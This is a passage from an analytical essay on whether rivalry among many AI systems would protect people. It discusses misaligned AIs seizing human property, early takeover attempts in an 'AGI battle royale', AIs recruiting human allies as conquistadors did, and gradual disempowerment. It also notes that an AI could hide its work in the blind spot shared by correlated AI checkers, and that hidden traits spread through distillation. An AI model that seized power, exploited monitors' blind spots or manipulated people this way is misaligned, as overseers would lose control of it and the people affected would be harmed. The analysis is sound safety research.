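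A rough calculation shows how much they would have to fear this. Suppose several equally rich AIs consider seizing everything humans own, which is a share h of all wealth. Each AI then faces a chance r of losing everything in a later round. If there are N AIs, each has (1 − h)/N now and would have 1/N after the seizure, which it would keep with probability 1 − r. Seizing human property therefore pays when

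r < h

AIs might not seize humans' wealth for fear that their own would be seized next. If humans own 5% of all wealth, a 6% risk of this is enough to deter the AIs, but if humans own 90%, the risk has to be above 90%. This fear protects people much better when they own little, but they would start out owning almost everything.

The economic damage from seizing humans' wealth would be another deterrent. Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. The economy was devastated, though war had already damaged it, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. If a seizure destroyed a fifth of all wealth and each AI then faced a 10% risk of being the next to lose its property, the AIs would gain only if humans had owned more than 28% of all wealth.

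Assadi also asks why the other 49 American states don't rob Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain mainly because robbing Alaska would destroy trust in property everywhere. But he accepts that Americans also care about Alaskans, and the example can't show how much each reason matters. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises the same difficulty. Either law or ordinary kindness might explain why societies don't rob left-handed people, and AIs may lack that kindness.

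Assadi names three conditions under which his argument fails. The first is a single superintelligence, which would have nobody to fear. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software, which could produce one, at 5–10%. The second is perfect coordination among AIs, which would then not need property law to keep the peace. He thinks this is unlikely, and that merely coordinating better than humans wouldn't make robbery worthwhile. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob him. The third is that the AIs might adopt a rule that only AIs can own things.

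That last possibility is the hardest to rule out, because AIs could treat robbing humans as a special case, which would make r small. A wide variety of AIs would make the distinction between humans and AIs less clear, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that mixtures of humans and machines would weaken it further. The paper also warns against separate laws for humans and AIs.

People who can't judge the contracts they sign or influence the rules could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. *On owning galaxies* argues that an advanced AI could get people to sign everything away in a binding contract. AIs with the right to vote might outnumber people and change the law.

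### Failed attacks as warnings

Rivalry might also help people by making AIs attack too early. The "AGI battle royale" argument begins with an AI that wants to rule the world to achieve a goal no other AI shares. Waiting makes this AI stronger, but developers keep releasing more AIs that it would have to beat. Even its own updated version could be a rival. If a developer replaces an AI that wants red paperclips with one that wants blue paperclips, the old AI's goal is lost.

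In a simple model, an AI's chance of ruling the world is its chance of defeating humans divided by the number of comparable AIs. The table starts with one AI that has a 1% chance of defeating humans. Either that chance or the number of AIs then doubles every year, while the other grows by half.

| | AI's strength doubles, rivals grow by half | Rivals double, AI's strength grows by half |
|---|---|---|
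| Now | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| After 3 years | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| After 6 years | 5.6% | 0.2% |

An AI whose strength grows faster than the number of rivals would do best to wait until it is almost certain to defeat humans. If the number of rivals grows faster, it would do best to attack immediately, although the attack would fail 99 times out of 100. In that second case, weak AIs would be the most reckless, and people would see many failed attacks before a strong AI was ready. Rivals might even help people stop an AI that was close to winning.

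Temporary alliances might also break down, because each AI would fear that its partner would strike first. In one illustration, two AIs that both wait get 50 points each. An AI that attacks a waiting partner gets 51 and leaves the partner 10, and if both attack, they get 20 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but attacking a waiting partner gains an AI only one point. If the attacker got 49 instead of 51, neither AI would have a reason to attack a partner it expected to wait.

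The battle royale depends on AIs that won't settle for part of the world. Otherwise, an AI with a 1% chance of victory would do better to accept a small but certain share, if people offered one and it believed them. Nobody knows the growth rates, so the model can't show whether early attacks are likely.

People also have to recognise a warning and respond to it. OpenAI took about a week to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A patient AI might even use warnings to its advantage by provoking a rival into a limited attack that frightened people into restricting new AIs while keeping older systems that seemed safe. That would slow the arrival of new rivals and give it more time.

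### Conquerors who fought one another

Conquerors can win even while fighting each other. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and no legal authority. The Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men fought a civil war with other Spaniards before they had finished conquering the Inca empire.

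The Spaniards exploited divisions among local peoples better than local rulers exploited divisions among the Spaniards. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

Rival AIs might recruit people to their side. An American AI and a Chinese AI, for example, could each persuade the people around it that the other was worse. Many people might distrust their own AI but obey it out of fear, and both AIs would gain power over their populations while the two countries fought. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover might look like a war between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up as the real rulers.

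Kokotajlo isn't a historian and presents these cases as suggestive. Critics pointed out that disease and disorder had weakened the Aztecs and Incas. He first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in chaotic times, but returned to his original view after reading more. Some historians also think "conquest" exaggerates what the Spaniards controlled in the early decades, since they mostly replaced the rulers at the top of unpopular empires. The Maya lived in many separate states and were much harder to subdue, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. So division can also help the weaker side, because an invader can't win by capturing one ruler.

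### What Tlaxcala gained from its alliance

Local peoples fared differently depending on the side they chose. Tlaxcala, a confederation of four small republics, had stayed independent though Aztec territory surrounded it. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* puts Tlaxcala's population in 1519 at about 150,000, in some 200 settlements. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés that year and then joined him. They sheltered his army after the Aztecs drove it out of Tenochtitlan in mid-1520, and helped take the city in 1521.

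The Spaniards divided most of central Mexico into *encomiendas*, grants that gave individual conquerors the labour and tribute of local people. But Tlaxcala remained a separate province under the Crown's protection, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Tlaxcallan soldiers*. King Charles V granted it the title of city in 1535. Its leaders worked hard to keep this status. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* recounts that around 1552 the city government commissioned an enormous painting of the conquest, showing how much the Tlaxcalans had contributed, and sent a copy to the king. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes the Tlaxcalans still reminding the Crown of their loyalty centuries later.

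But the Tlaxcalans lost their independence and petitioned for almost two centuries to be freed from tribute. They also fought in later Spanish conquests, including the conquest of Guatemala. Weapons and Warfare reports that the number of households fell from 120,000 in 1520 to 60,000 in 1538, and partly blames war and migration. Smallpox had also reached the region in 1520. These numbers are doubtful, because 120,000 households would mean about half a million people, more than three times Indigenous Mexico's estimate.

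Other allies did worse. The Purépecha, who ruled a state in western Mexico, sided with Spain from 1522, but the Spaniards attacked them in 1529. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region.

Tlaxcala's advantages seem to have depended partly on division among the Spaniards. Settlers wanted local labour for themselves, while the king had reason to keep loyal subjects who answered directly to him, so the Tlaxcalans could appeal to one against the other. Rival AIs might give people a similar chance. But the Tlaxcalans also remained useful to the Spaniards for decades. In 1591, 70 years after the siege, the viceroy had them found six colonies on Mexico's dangerous northern frontier. People allied to an AI might lose their bargaining power as soon as machines could do everything they did.

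### Damage from wars between AIs

AIs that didn't want to harm people could still destroy things people need while fighting one another. They would have reason to capture power stations and chip factories intact, but less reason to spare farmland or drinking water. An attack on a power grid to shut down a rival's data centre would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. A biological weapon could kill the people working for a rival AI without damaging any machines.

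Wars between AIs might be less destructive than human ones. If both AIs could see who would win, the loser might surrender after some hacking and manoeuvring and keep a smaller share of power. But AIs, like the states in Fearon's account, may fight even when both would prefer a settlement. People would have little influence over how destructive the war was.

### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, describes how competition could take control away from people without any war. The story goes roughly like this:

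1. Several companies sell software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly.
2. Companies that automate more can make decisions and negotiate deals faster. Others have to copy them or fall behind, and software replaces even some chief executives.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another. Together they can keep producing without anyone outside the group, which Critch calls the production web. They replace nearly all their workers and give them generous retirement packages.
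4. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow their transactions.
5. The companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to show in court that they are doing harm. Even their boards can't tell whether they are serving people or just keeping them content.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't live.

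Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that leads to the same result whichever agents carry out each step. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. Rivalry makes people less safe in this story because any company that slows down to check what its software is doing loses out to its rivals.

The story also depends on misaligned AI. Each company's goals come from a large network that developers trained to make profits, and nobody fully understands those goals. Shareholders and directors need oxygen too, and if their AIs reliably told them what was happening and followed their instructions, they could order the companies to stop at any point before the last step. One company might still hesitate to stop alone, but all the owners would want a rule that bound every company.

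### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes a broader argument that doesn't require a group of runaway companies. Governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote or shop elsewhere, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices. If AIs can do these things more cheaply, institutions have less reason to care what people want.

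The economy, the state and culture could each change in this way. Employers would no longer have to offer wages and conditions that attracted workers. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police would have less to fear from strikes or mass protests. Some states with large oil revenues already depend less on taxing their citizens, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable. AIs could produce much of what people read and watch, and eventually spread ideas among themselves that did people no good.

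Changes in one area could make other areas worse. Companies with more money can influence politicians, who can then weaken the rules that limit those companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares many of the replies he heard to a shell game, because they keep moving the problem somewhere else. People discussing the economy assume the state will redistribute the gains. When the discussion turns to the state, they assume something else, such as the economy or culture, will keep it in check.

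Property is the most obvious remedy. If AIs keep respecting ownership, people with shares or pensions could live well without working, as retirees already do in most rich countries. However, retirees vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. AIs don't have a similar reason to support humans, since they don't expect to become human, though older AIs might worry about how newer ones will treat systems that can no longer compete. Ownership also wouldn't help people who owned nothing when their labour lost its value.

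### Could people keep up with AI rivals?

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason for optimism. Under this assumption, a group of people with aligned AIs and resources similar to a misaligned AI's could match any strategy it uses to gain influence over the long-term future, and gain about as much. The name comes from a game theory argument that a player can't be doomed to lose if they could use the opponent's winning strategy themselves.

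The assumption implies that if people and their aligned AIs start with 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AIs start with 1%, people would end up with about 99% of the influence. In the production web, this means that human-owned companies with aligned AIs could automate and reinvest as quickly as any others, and their owners could decide later how to spend the profits.

Even a small disadvantage for people could undermine this protection if it lasted. Suppose the misaligned AIs' resources grew 4% a year faster than people's, perhaps because making AIs safe costs money. The misaligned AIs would take about 117 years to go from 1% of the total to half. If their resources grew 50% a year faster, it would take about 11 years. A slow rise would give people time to correct mistakes, but if AI speeds up the whole economy, gaps in growth could be much larger than they are now.

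Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. People need food, clean air and protection from disease, so a rival AI can threaten them in ways they can't match. It may also be easier for an AI to mislead people than for their own AIs to keep them well informed. These weaknesses matter most in a war, where rivals could attack people instead of outgrowing them.

The assumption also treats people as one side. Most people have little capital. If a few thousand people owned nearly all the aligned AIs, they could match every move a misaligned AI made while everyone else lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues' warning would still apply to most people, even though humans as a whole had kept control.

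Later arguments have mostly been about this gap. One commenter on *On owning galaxies* expected future AIs to be aligned roughly as companies intend, serving users, obeying national law and deferring to some kind of corporate board. The commenter argued that today's system of government and money would then probably develop into the new one, because rich people and officials want to preserve it and nobody would have time to replace it. Another commenter replied that new technology often lets new elites displace old ones, as industrialists displaced landowners. In both scenarios the AIs are aligned, but most people would still depend on a small group's willingness to keep sharing.

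## Can people keep several AI systems in balance on purpose?

People who want a lasting balance among AIs have proposed several ways to create one. Each proposal depends on at least one of four conditions: the AIs are comparable in strength, they are independent of one another, defence is at least as easy as attack, or somebody can enforce the rules.

### Proposals for spreading power out

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, published the book *Gaming the Future* in 2022. Its central hope is that a variety of AIs would check one another as the branches of the US government do. AIs would deal with people and each other only by voluntary agreement, and an AI that broke a contract would find it harder to get hired. Property rights and cryptographic trading systems would support these dealings. Ideally, new AIs would find these institutions useful enough to join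 rather than replace.

*Gaming the Future* therefore depends on rules that the AIs can't rewrite together. In a blog post responding to the book, Bayesian Investor notes that the constitution works because politicians have limited ability to collude, and expects AIs to have better tools for cooperating. It's also unclear which dealings count as voluntary. For example, enough computers could give off so much heat that the Earth became hard for people to live on, without any AI breaking a contract.

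Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in 2023. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as air filters that stop infections and software that is hard to hack. If protection is cheap, people can survive some AIs behaving badly. The plan works only if defence is at least as easy as attack and stays that way as AIs improve.

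Buterin was wary of relying only on a balance among AIs. Ethereum's community had tried to stop any one program from running most of its network, and the leading program's share had fallen from over 70% to under 45%. But this had taken deliberate, coordinated effort, and he worried that a balance among superintelligent AIs would be inherently unstable.

Open-weight release, which lets anyone download a model and modify it, can bring many developers close to the strength of the best public model, but it doesn't give them the leaders' computing power. For open release to keep AI systems in balance, defence must also be at least as easy as attack, because attackers get the same model and the developer can't take it back. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes releasing very powerful systems and hoping for the best as even worse than relying on companies'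 own safeguards.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) want states to deter one another from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI. If one state seemed to be heading for a monopoly, a rival could secretly degrade its training runs or, in the extreme case, physically damage its data centres. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the world is already close to it. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

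Deterrence works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and can still damage it. Attacking data centres therefore has to stay easier than defending them, whereas Buterin wants defence to have the advantage. Both could hold if people became hard to attack and data centres remained exposed to missiles. But software that nobody could hack would also protect a training run from quiet sabotage, leaving rivals with only the responses most likely to start a war. Deterrence also does little for countries that can't threaten a superpower's data centres, and nothing to spread power within a country.

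Countries outside the United States and China could instead build a leading AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" and argues that it could feasibly produce frontier models. The main obstacle is matching the strength of the US and China. The *Blueprint* estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. If all countries outside the US and China pooled their computing power, they would have 10%, less than a seventh of the American share.

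The partnership would compare better with individual companies. If five American companies each held a fifth of the US total, each would have 15% of the world's computing power. A partnership with most of the remaining 10% could plausibly compete with one of them, but not with a single American project that combined all five.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Having many AIs check one another helps only if they don't all miss the same things. Bayesian Investor imagines people building an enormous number of AIs, each with nearly human values and some random errors. If the errors were unrelated and the AIs had equal bargaining power, the errors would cancel out, and the AIs would agree on what people want. Bayesian Investor calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect the errors to be mostly unrelated.

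Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how similar models' mistakes are. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so the researchers measured agreement beyond chance and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

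They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across all nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

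Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

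### What shared mistakes do to a panel of checkers

A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If *k* checkers have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the panel is worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent checkers. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always fail together.

| Checkers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
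|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of 0.4, no panel can be worth more than 2.5 independent checkers, however large it is.

Real panels fall in this range. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges on a different task, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

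Shared errors can severely weaken safety checks. Suppose each of ten checkers misses 20% of dangerous flaws. If their errors are independent, all ten miss the same flaw about once in ten million cases. Now suppose that 9% of flaws are in a blind spot that all ten share, and each checker independently misses about 12% of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.4, close to the level Kohli measured. But all ten now miss the same 9% of flaws. Adding a second checker cuts the share of missed flaws from 20% to about 10%, and the next eight cut it by only about one more percentage point.

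An AI that knew about the checkers' blind spot could hide its work there without colluding with any of them. Drexler's proposed safeguards against collusion, such as using critics with different training, would help only if the training differed enough to change what the critics overlook.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how much similarity these studies have found. Two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam, even if neither copied the other. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the estimated difficulty of each question, the similarity that Goel and Kim had found shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative.

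But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues studied only OpenAI models, the models didn't seem alike. The similarity appeared only after they added models from other companies. Their results could therefore mean either that models have little in common or that nearly all of them are so similar that the data can't reveal it.

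If all ten checkers on a panel miss a flaw, it gets through whether they share a blind spot or the flaw is just hard to see. The reason does affect the remedy, because different training could remove a blind spot, while a hard problem needs more capable checkers. These studies also used exam-style questions, and models that make similar mistakes on exams may still have different goals.

### Where the similarity comes from

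Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of similarity between AI systems, because leading developers all train on large collections of text from the internet. The evidence is indirect. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied why a single model keeps giving nearly the same answer to open-ended requests. They trained a model on one example that compared time to a sandwich, then asked it 100 times for a metaphor about time. It chose a river 48% of the time, and the sandwich didn't become a common answer. Repeating the unusual example five to seven times did change the model's answers.

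Fortier and colleagues conclude that the habit comes from the first stage of training, on raw text, and that later training mostly reveals or strengthens it. They studied sameness within models, so their results don't explain why models from different companies are alike. But if those companies start with much the same text, small changes late in training may not make their models very different.

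Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which is called distillation. This can pass on more than they intend. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model that liked owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on that data came to like owls too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the same effect in seven new tasks. Harmful tendencies can spread this way even after developers filter out all visible traces of them.

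*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that researchers don't see this effect when the two models come from different starting models. So two companies that each train a model from scratch have some protection against passing on hidden traits. A thousand companies that adapt the same open-weight model have much less, because their systems share a starting point. Releasing open-weight models could therefore greatly increase the number of AI owners while adding few independent AIs.

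### More developers, more chances to fail

Critics of keeping several AI systems in balance on purpose worry that every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on how many developers must fail to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI.

| Developers | One failure is enough | More than half must fail |
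|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.0003% |

Ten developers are eight times as dangerous as one if a single escaped AI can do irreversible harm (the left-hand column), but far safer than one if the other AIs can contain it (the right-hand column). Defence is therefore the most important of the four conditions. Buterin's proposal would make containment more likely, and widely available weapons that nobody could stop would make it less likely.

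Correlated failures weaken the case for plurality in the right-hand column and strengthen it in the left-hand one. If all ten developers used such similar methods that they failed together or not at all, the risk would be 5% in every row. The similarity that weakens a panel of checkers would also make extra developers less dangerous, but it would remove the protection they were supposed to provide.

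Racing can also raise the risk for each developer. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes four ways a race can end: the participants stop by agreement or outside force, one side wins and stops the others, the sides destroy one another's ability to race, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. According to the essay, a side close to winning should expect a pre-emptive attack of the kind Fearon's theory predicts, and some of its rivals would have nuclear weapons.

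If several sides reach superintelligence at about the same time, the essay predicts that they will lose control of it, because racing leaves little time for careful work. If they do keep control, they become hostile parties with extremely powerful weapons, which the essay argues would also lead to war. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also expect rivals to attack a project close to winning, but they conclude that nobody will let a project get that close. The disagreement is about whether governments would see the danger soon enough and judge one another's reactions correctly.

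### One project or a halt

A single project wouldn't have to race anyone and could stop to fix problems. People would also have only one project to secure, though *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that even this might be difficult. A US project built with today's supply chains could have Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices hidden in its data centres, and moving production to America would take years that the country may not have.

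Rival countries might also refuse to tolerate a single national project. Keep The Future Human argues that no existing institution could build such an AI without inviting immediate attack, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone and a controlled one would threaten its owner's enemies. Running the project internationally would ease that fear, but countries would first have to agree on who gives the AI its orders.

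Daniel Kokotajlo's main objection to a single AI project is that it would be dangerous even if it succeeded. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he again raised the possibility that a company could gain control of the US government, this time through superintelligences that obeyed its chief executive. He argued that having several companies isn't enough if they are all in one country, because the government could nationalise them and leave one person in charge of every AI. Courts and legislatures couldn't check that person if they didn't know how the AIs were trained or what they were doing.

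*Gaming the Future* also argues that a unipolar takeover is unlikely to be benevolent, because powerful positions attract people who want power. Bayesian Investor agrees that a world dictator is frightening but would rather live under an AI that faithfully served Vladimir Putin's goals than die. The more likely people think a multipolar race is to kill everyone, the more reason they have to accept concentration of power.

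A halt would avoid both dangers while it lasted. Nearly every country that could build advanced AI would have to agree to it, and the agreement would have to hold as chips, algorithms and governments changed.

### The AI 2040 plan

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for a middle course. In this plan, which is a recommendation and not a forecast, the US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its supporters call it Plan A and compare it with a full-speed race (D), a short American slowdown (C), a slowdown combined with efforts to hold China back (B), and a complete shutdown (S).

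80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises an interview with Kokotajlo that sets out four principles:

- Governments ban the rapid self-improvement that could let one project pull far ahead.
- Developers publish what happens in the data centres where they do research and train models.
- Several companies in several countries are allowed to catch up.
- If the agreement collapses, countries destroy the data centres built since it began.

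Kokotajlo expects the first two principles to produce the third. If every company can read the leaders' methods and nobody is pulling far ahead, followers should catch up. Inspectors from several countries would monitor the research data centres. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training a new model.

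The fourth principle deals with an objection that critics call "dry tinder". The world would keep building chips during the agreement, so a race that restarted later would go much faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI progress about three times faster, and a hundred times as much would make it about ten times faster. At ten times the speed, if going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year when the agreement began, it might take about five weeks. Countries could prevent this by giving rivals switches that disable the new data centres, or by building them abroad, where a rival could destroy them without attacking its opponent's territory. In one example, the US would build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

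The plan therefore uses transparency to keep the AIs comparable in strength, and inspections and the threat of destruction for enforcement. Keeping the AIs independent may be harder. The plan relies on separately trained AIs to monitor one another, but if companies could all read the best methods, they would probably adopt them. Their AIs might then become more alike than they are now and share more blind spots.

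*Total research transparency would be nice*, an EA Forum post by a METR staff member, argues that total transparency would also wipe out much of the value of the companies' secrets and require the US to give up a large part of its lead over China. The post predicts that people will have to settle for a more limited system in which outside auditors inspect the companies.

The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives governments a way to see and destroy computing power but almost no procedure for deciding which uses to allow. In the comments, one of the plan's supporters conceded that the US and China could start with Plan A and drift into a more authoritarian version, but replied that other plans carry the same risk and that Plan A at least puts advanced AI in the hands of more companies in more countries. The supporter also thought the plan would still work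 reasonably well without its ban on open-weight models.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that governments would leave the companies private. The reader argued that if presidents came to see AI as a matter of national survival, taking over the companies would be simpler and more popular than an agreement with China. That would replace several American companies with one state-run project.

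The team behind the plan estimates a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he still considers it the least bad option he knows of. He says about 1,000 AI company employees have since signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development.

### Which way current policies push

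US export controls on advanced chips push toward concentration in one country, because they make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. Kokotajlo put the American lead over China at about six months, and Plans B and C depend on keeping it. Nationalising the American companies would concentrate power further.

Other policies favour having many AI systems. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open-weight models, and the EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some of its paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which it calls "gigafactories".

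These policies affect who owns AI more than how independent the AIs are of one another. A European company that adapts an American open-weight model in a European data centre gives Europe more control, but the model keeps much of what it learned in its original training. Adding a truly different checker would probably mean training a model from scratch on different data, which costs far more and might produce a weaker model.
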